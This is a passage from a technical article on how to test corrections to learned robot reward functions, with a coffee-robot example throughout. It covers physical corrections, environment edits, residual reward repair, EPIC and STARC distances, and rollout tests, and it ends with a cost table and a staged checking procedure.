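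The second study, with twelve people, compared updating all the weights at once with updating one at a time. It measured the learned reward directly, using the dot product between the final and true weights, and also measured the regret of the path the arm took. The one-at-a-time method ended with weights significantly better aligned with the true ones when two weights needed correcting, but not when only one did. The choice of method had no significant main effect on the regret of the executed path, although its effect varied with the task. Someone who only watched the arm could easily have missed that the two methods had learned different rewards.

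As the formula is written, the dot product grows with the size of the learned weights, so it isn't a reward distance. If the true weights are (1, 0), learned weights of (1, 0) score 1, while (2, 2) score 2 even though the second weight is wrong. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors would fix this.

Comparing weights has the advantage of showing that the coffee robot's penalty for people is missing, even if no test layout has a person in it. The true weights for length, laptop and person are (−1, −3, −3), and the corrected ones are (−1, −3, 0). But this only works if the reward is a weighted sum of features that humans understand, and if one of those features represents people. A neural network provides no such list of features, and the comparison changes if someone measures length in centimetres instead of metres.

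People often need several pushes to correct one fault. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, model how a person trades an immediate improvement against better performance later in the task. In remote and in-person experiments, they compared their approach with methods that treat each push as independent or wait for the final path. They report that people conveyed their objective best when the robot reasoned about the whole sequence. This is evidence about the learning method, but a particular reward learned this way would still need its own check.

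### Which object did the person mean?

A push also doesn't show which object the person cared about. The coffee robot could have learned to avoid that part of the desk even when the laptop isn't there. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested this kind of ambiguity with a laptop that the robot should avoid and, beside it, a cup that the robot doesn't need to avoid.

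The researchers taught the robot in two ways. They either moved the arm from a bad position to a good one, or kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop out of its way, so that the improvement could come only from moving the laptop. They then put the laptop in a new place and compared the learned feature with the true one over the arm's reachable space.

None of the models tested learned from the arm movements alone that the laptop was what mattered. They all gave high costs to the area where the laptop and cup had first stood. With edits to the scene, one model learned something close to the true feature, using hand-built descriptions of where each object was relative to the gripper. Two models that worked out such relations themselves marked too wide an area as costly, and an older method that lacked enough information about the scene failed to link the cost to the laptop.

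The researchers judged success only by comparing feature values, and they trained no policy on them. They used mean squared error, Spearman rank correlation, and a measure of how well each model identified the high-cost areas. Unlike EPIC and STARC, these measures don't remove potential shaping, but that matters less here because the models learn a single feature scaled to between 0 and 1, not a whole reward. The comparison can't show whether a high-cost area that is too wide would do any harm. A robot with enough room would take a slightly longer path, but one in a narrow gap between the laptop and a wall might not move at all. The researchers also made all the corrections themselves, so the results don't show how well other people would choose their edits.

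Moving the laptop is the important step for a tester. If the laptop had stayed in place, a rollout test could have passed both a reward that avoids the laptop and one that avoids that spot on the table.

### Repairs learned from preferences

Other researchers keep the faulty reward and learn a correction to add to it. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) combines a reward based on prior knowledge with a correction learned from human preferences. It reports that policies converged faster in simulation and on a physical robot arm, including when the prior reward was defective. Faster convergence is weak evidence that the final reward is right, because potential shaping alone can speed up training and a policy can also converge quickly on the wrong behaviour.

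Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose repair loop compares each new policy with a reference policy, also learn an added correction $g$. They try to keep it small wherever the original reward was already right:

$$\mathcal L(g) = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{agree}}\bigl[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\bigr] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{disagree}}\bigl[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\bigr]$$

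Here $g(\tau)$ is the correction's discounted total along the run $\tau$. The first term fits people's preferences. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages any change on pairs of runs that the original reward ranked correctly. The $\lambda_2$ term discourages raising the preferred run's reward on pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, so the loss tends to lower the other run's reward instead. Both penalties shrink as the method collects more pairs that the original reward ranks correctly.

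In layout A of the coffee robot example, the reference policy always takes the long route. The first learned reward picks the short route, but the owner prefers the long one. Minimizing the loss then lowers the short route's reward until it is below the long route's. The middle route now has the highest reward, so the robot takes it. This is the best route, and the robot found it after a single comparison that didn't include it.

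The method can also stop too early. Suppose the reference policy takes the short route and the current reward is highest for the long one. The owner also prefers the long route to the short one, so the loss doesn't change the reward, and the robot never tries the middle route. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example, in which the repaired reward leads to a policy that beats the reference policy but never to the best one.

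They judged success by the return of trained policies under the true reward, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. They did not measure a reward distance. When they retrained the insulin-dosing policy, it eventually got worse with longer training, so they suggested training any new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. That may be sensible, but the test result then applies only to that length of training, and anyone who trains for longer needs to test again.

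The simplest of their tasks shows how a reward can fit people's preferences and still be wrong. An agent has to water all the tomatoes in a small grid, and the true reward counts only the first visit to each one. A standard method learned the reward from scratch using 1,800 simulated preferences, many of which favoured the run with more visits to tomato squares. The learned reward counted every visit, so the trained agent stayed on one tomato. A single test rollout exposes this error, but held-out comparisons might not reveal it if they come from runs in which the agent never stands still on a tomato.

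In the same grid, the original reward also gives the agent credit for visiting a sprinkler that only makes the tomatoes look watered. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied the residual method there, the first policy went straight to the sprinkler. Its better runs passed more of the three tomatoes along its route, so the correction raised the reward around them. The next policy went back to the same area, and the method never collected runs from the upper half of the grid. More rounds of feedback didn't help because they all concerned the same few squares.

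In this grid, the repair loop failed to reach near-optimal performance when it started from a random reward instead of an imperfect one that somebody had designed. It also did worse when the researchers doubled the noise in the simulated preferences, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90 per cent of the time was labelled correctly 75 per cent of the time.

Each round also needs many labels. The researchers paired every sampled run of the new policy with every sampled run of the reference policy, which gave 361 comparisons a round in the grid and traffic tasks and 6,241 in the lockdown task. A program labeled them all, but a person taking 30 seconds for each would need three hours for 361 and 52 hours for 6,241.

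### Regression tests and measured distances

The correction made in layout A worsened the coffee robot's behaviour in layout B. Software engineers guard against this kind of problem with regression tests, which check after every change that what worked before still works. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to rewards. Its procedure searches for states where the reward may be wrong, starting near the available data and looking more closely around any flaw it finds. For each verified flaw, it proposes a local change to the reward and keeps the change only if it passes a test against a protected set of expert behaviour.

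Local changes suit faults confined to one small region, like the mirage. They work less well for the coffee robot, which has to avoid people wherever they stand. A patch for the middle route wouldn't make it avoid a person on the long one. The protected set also guards only recorded behaviour against damage. The paper suggests that human reviewers could supply findings too, but doesn't evaluate this.

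*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* is one of the few of these studies that measured a reward distance after a correction. The calculation requires a set of observations with their true rewards. The researchers collected 2,000, half from a random policy and half from a policy trained on the true reward. For a task in which a robot hand turns a cube, they instead rendered 10,000 random rotations of the cube. This sampling gives a good spread of observations for little effort, but the 2,000 observations include none from a policy trained on the learned reward, which is the policy most likely to reach states that the learned reward overvalues.

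In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, EPIC distances hardly predicted benchmark scores. However, the researchers also used those scores to decide when to stop training each policy, which affected the reward each round kept. The rewards whose distances they measured had therefore already been through a kind of rollout test, which probably left few bad ones for a distance to detect.

### What each check costs and where it goes wrong

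The table assumes a robot arm with a simulator and a reward that a program can query. "Reference" means the intended reward where a benchmark supplies it, or a proxy fitted to human labels. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reward-distance metrics particularly when a data set with true rewards already exists, because the tester then doesn't need new labels or a trained policy.

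| Check | Inputs | Computing | Human effort | Typical false pass | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking held-out runs | Corrected reward, varied runs, a person's preferences | Minutes | Dozens to hundreds of comparisons | None of the runs shows the fault | The judge makes mistakes |
| EPIC distance | Corrected reward, reference, transitions | Seconds to hours, or days for a large reward model | Little with a true reward, a lot for a proxy | The fault is rare or missing in the coverage | The rewards differ only in ways that have no effect in this environment |
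| STARC distance | As for EPIC, plus next states drawn from the right dynamics | A value network for each reward | As for EPIC | The fault is rare in the coverage, or the dynamics later change | Estimation error, or a wrong order among options the robot never takes |
| Rollout test in simulation | Corrected reward, simulator, training algorithm, a judge | A training run for each seed and environment | Designing environments and watching runs | No environment triggers the fault, or training doesn't find it | Training fails on a good reward |
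| Runs on the real robot | A trained policy, the robot, a supervisor | Little | Hours of resetting and watching | Too few runs, or the supervisor steps in before the failure | The simulator in which the policy trained doesn't match the robot |

It makes sense to start with the checks that can reject a correction quickly and safely, and to test on the real robot last. A correction that passes one stage still needs to go through the next.

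1. **Prepare the cases before making the correction.** Hold back some runs for people to compare, list the environments that matter, and decide how much regret is acceptable. For the coffee robot, the list should include a person on each route and a case with each route blocked.
2. **Rank the held-out runs with both the old and the new reward.** The owner answers three questions about layout B, and the corrected reward gets two of them wrong. This takes minutes and is enough to reject the correction.
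3. **Measure a distance, if there is a reference.** Use EPIC if the robot will work under several sets of dynamics, and STARC if it will stay in one environment that the tester can simulate. Measure a shaped copy of the reference first, to see how large the estimation error is, and report each layout or source of transitions separately. Without a reference, skip this step and put the time into more comparisons.
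4. **Train several new policies in simulation.** Start them from scratch, train them at least as long as anyone will later, and run them in both random and hand-made environments. If one behaves badly, check whether the corrected reward ranks a trusted policy above it before blaming the reward.
5. **Repeat the ranking and the distance on the new policies' transitions.** A fault that was rare in the earlier coverage may now be common.
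6. **Run the best policy on the real robot.** Begin with an empty cup and at low speed, then repeat the trips under working conditions, and count every intervention by the supervisor as a failure.

If any step reveals a fault, the tester adds the case to the list, corrects the reward and starts again from the ranking. The earlier cases stay on the list because a new correction may undo an earlier one.
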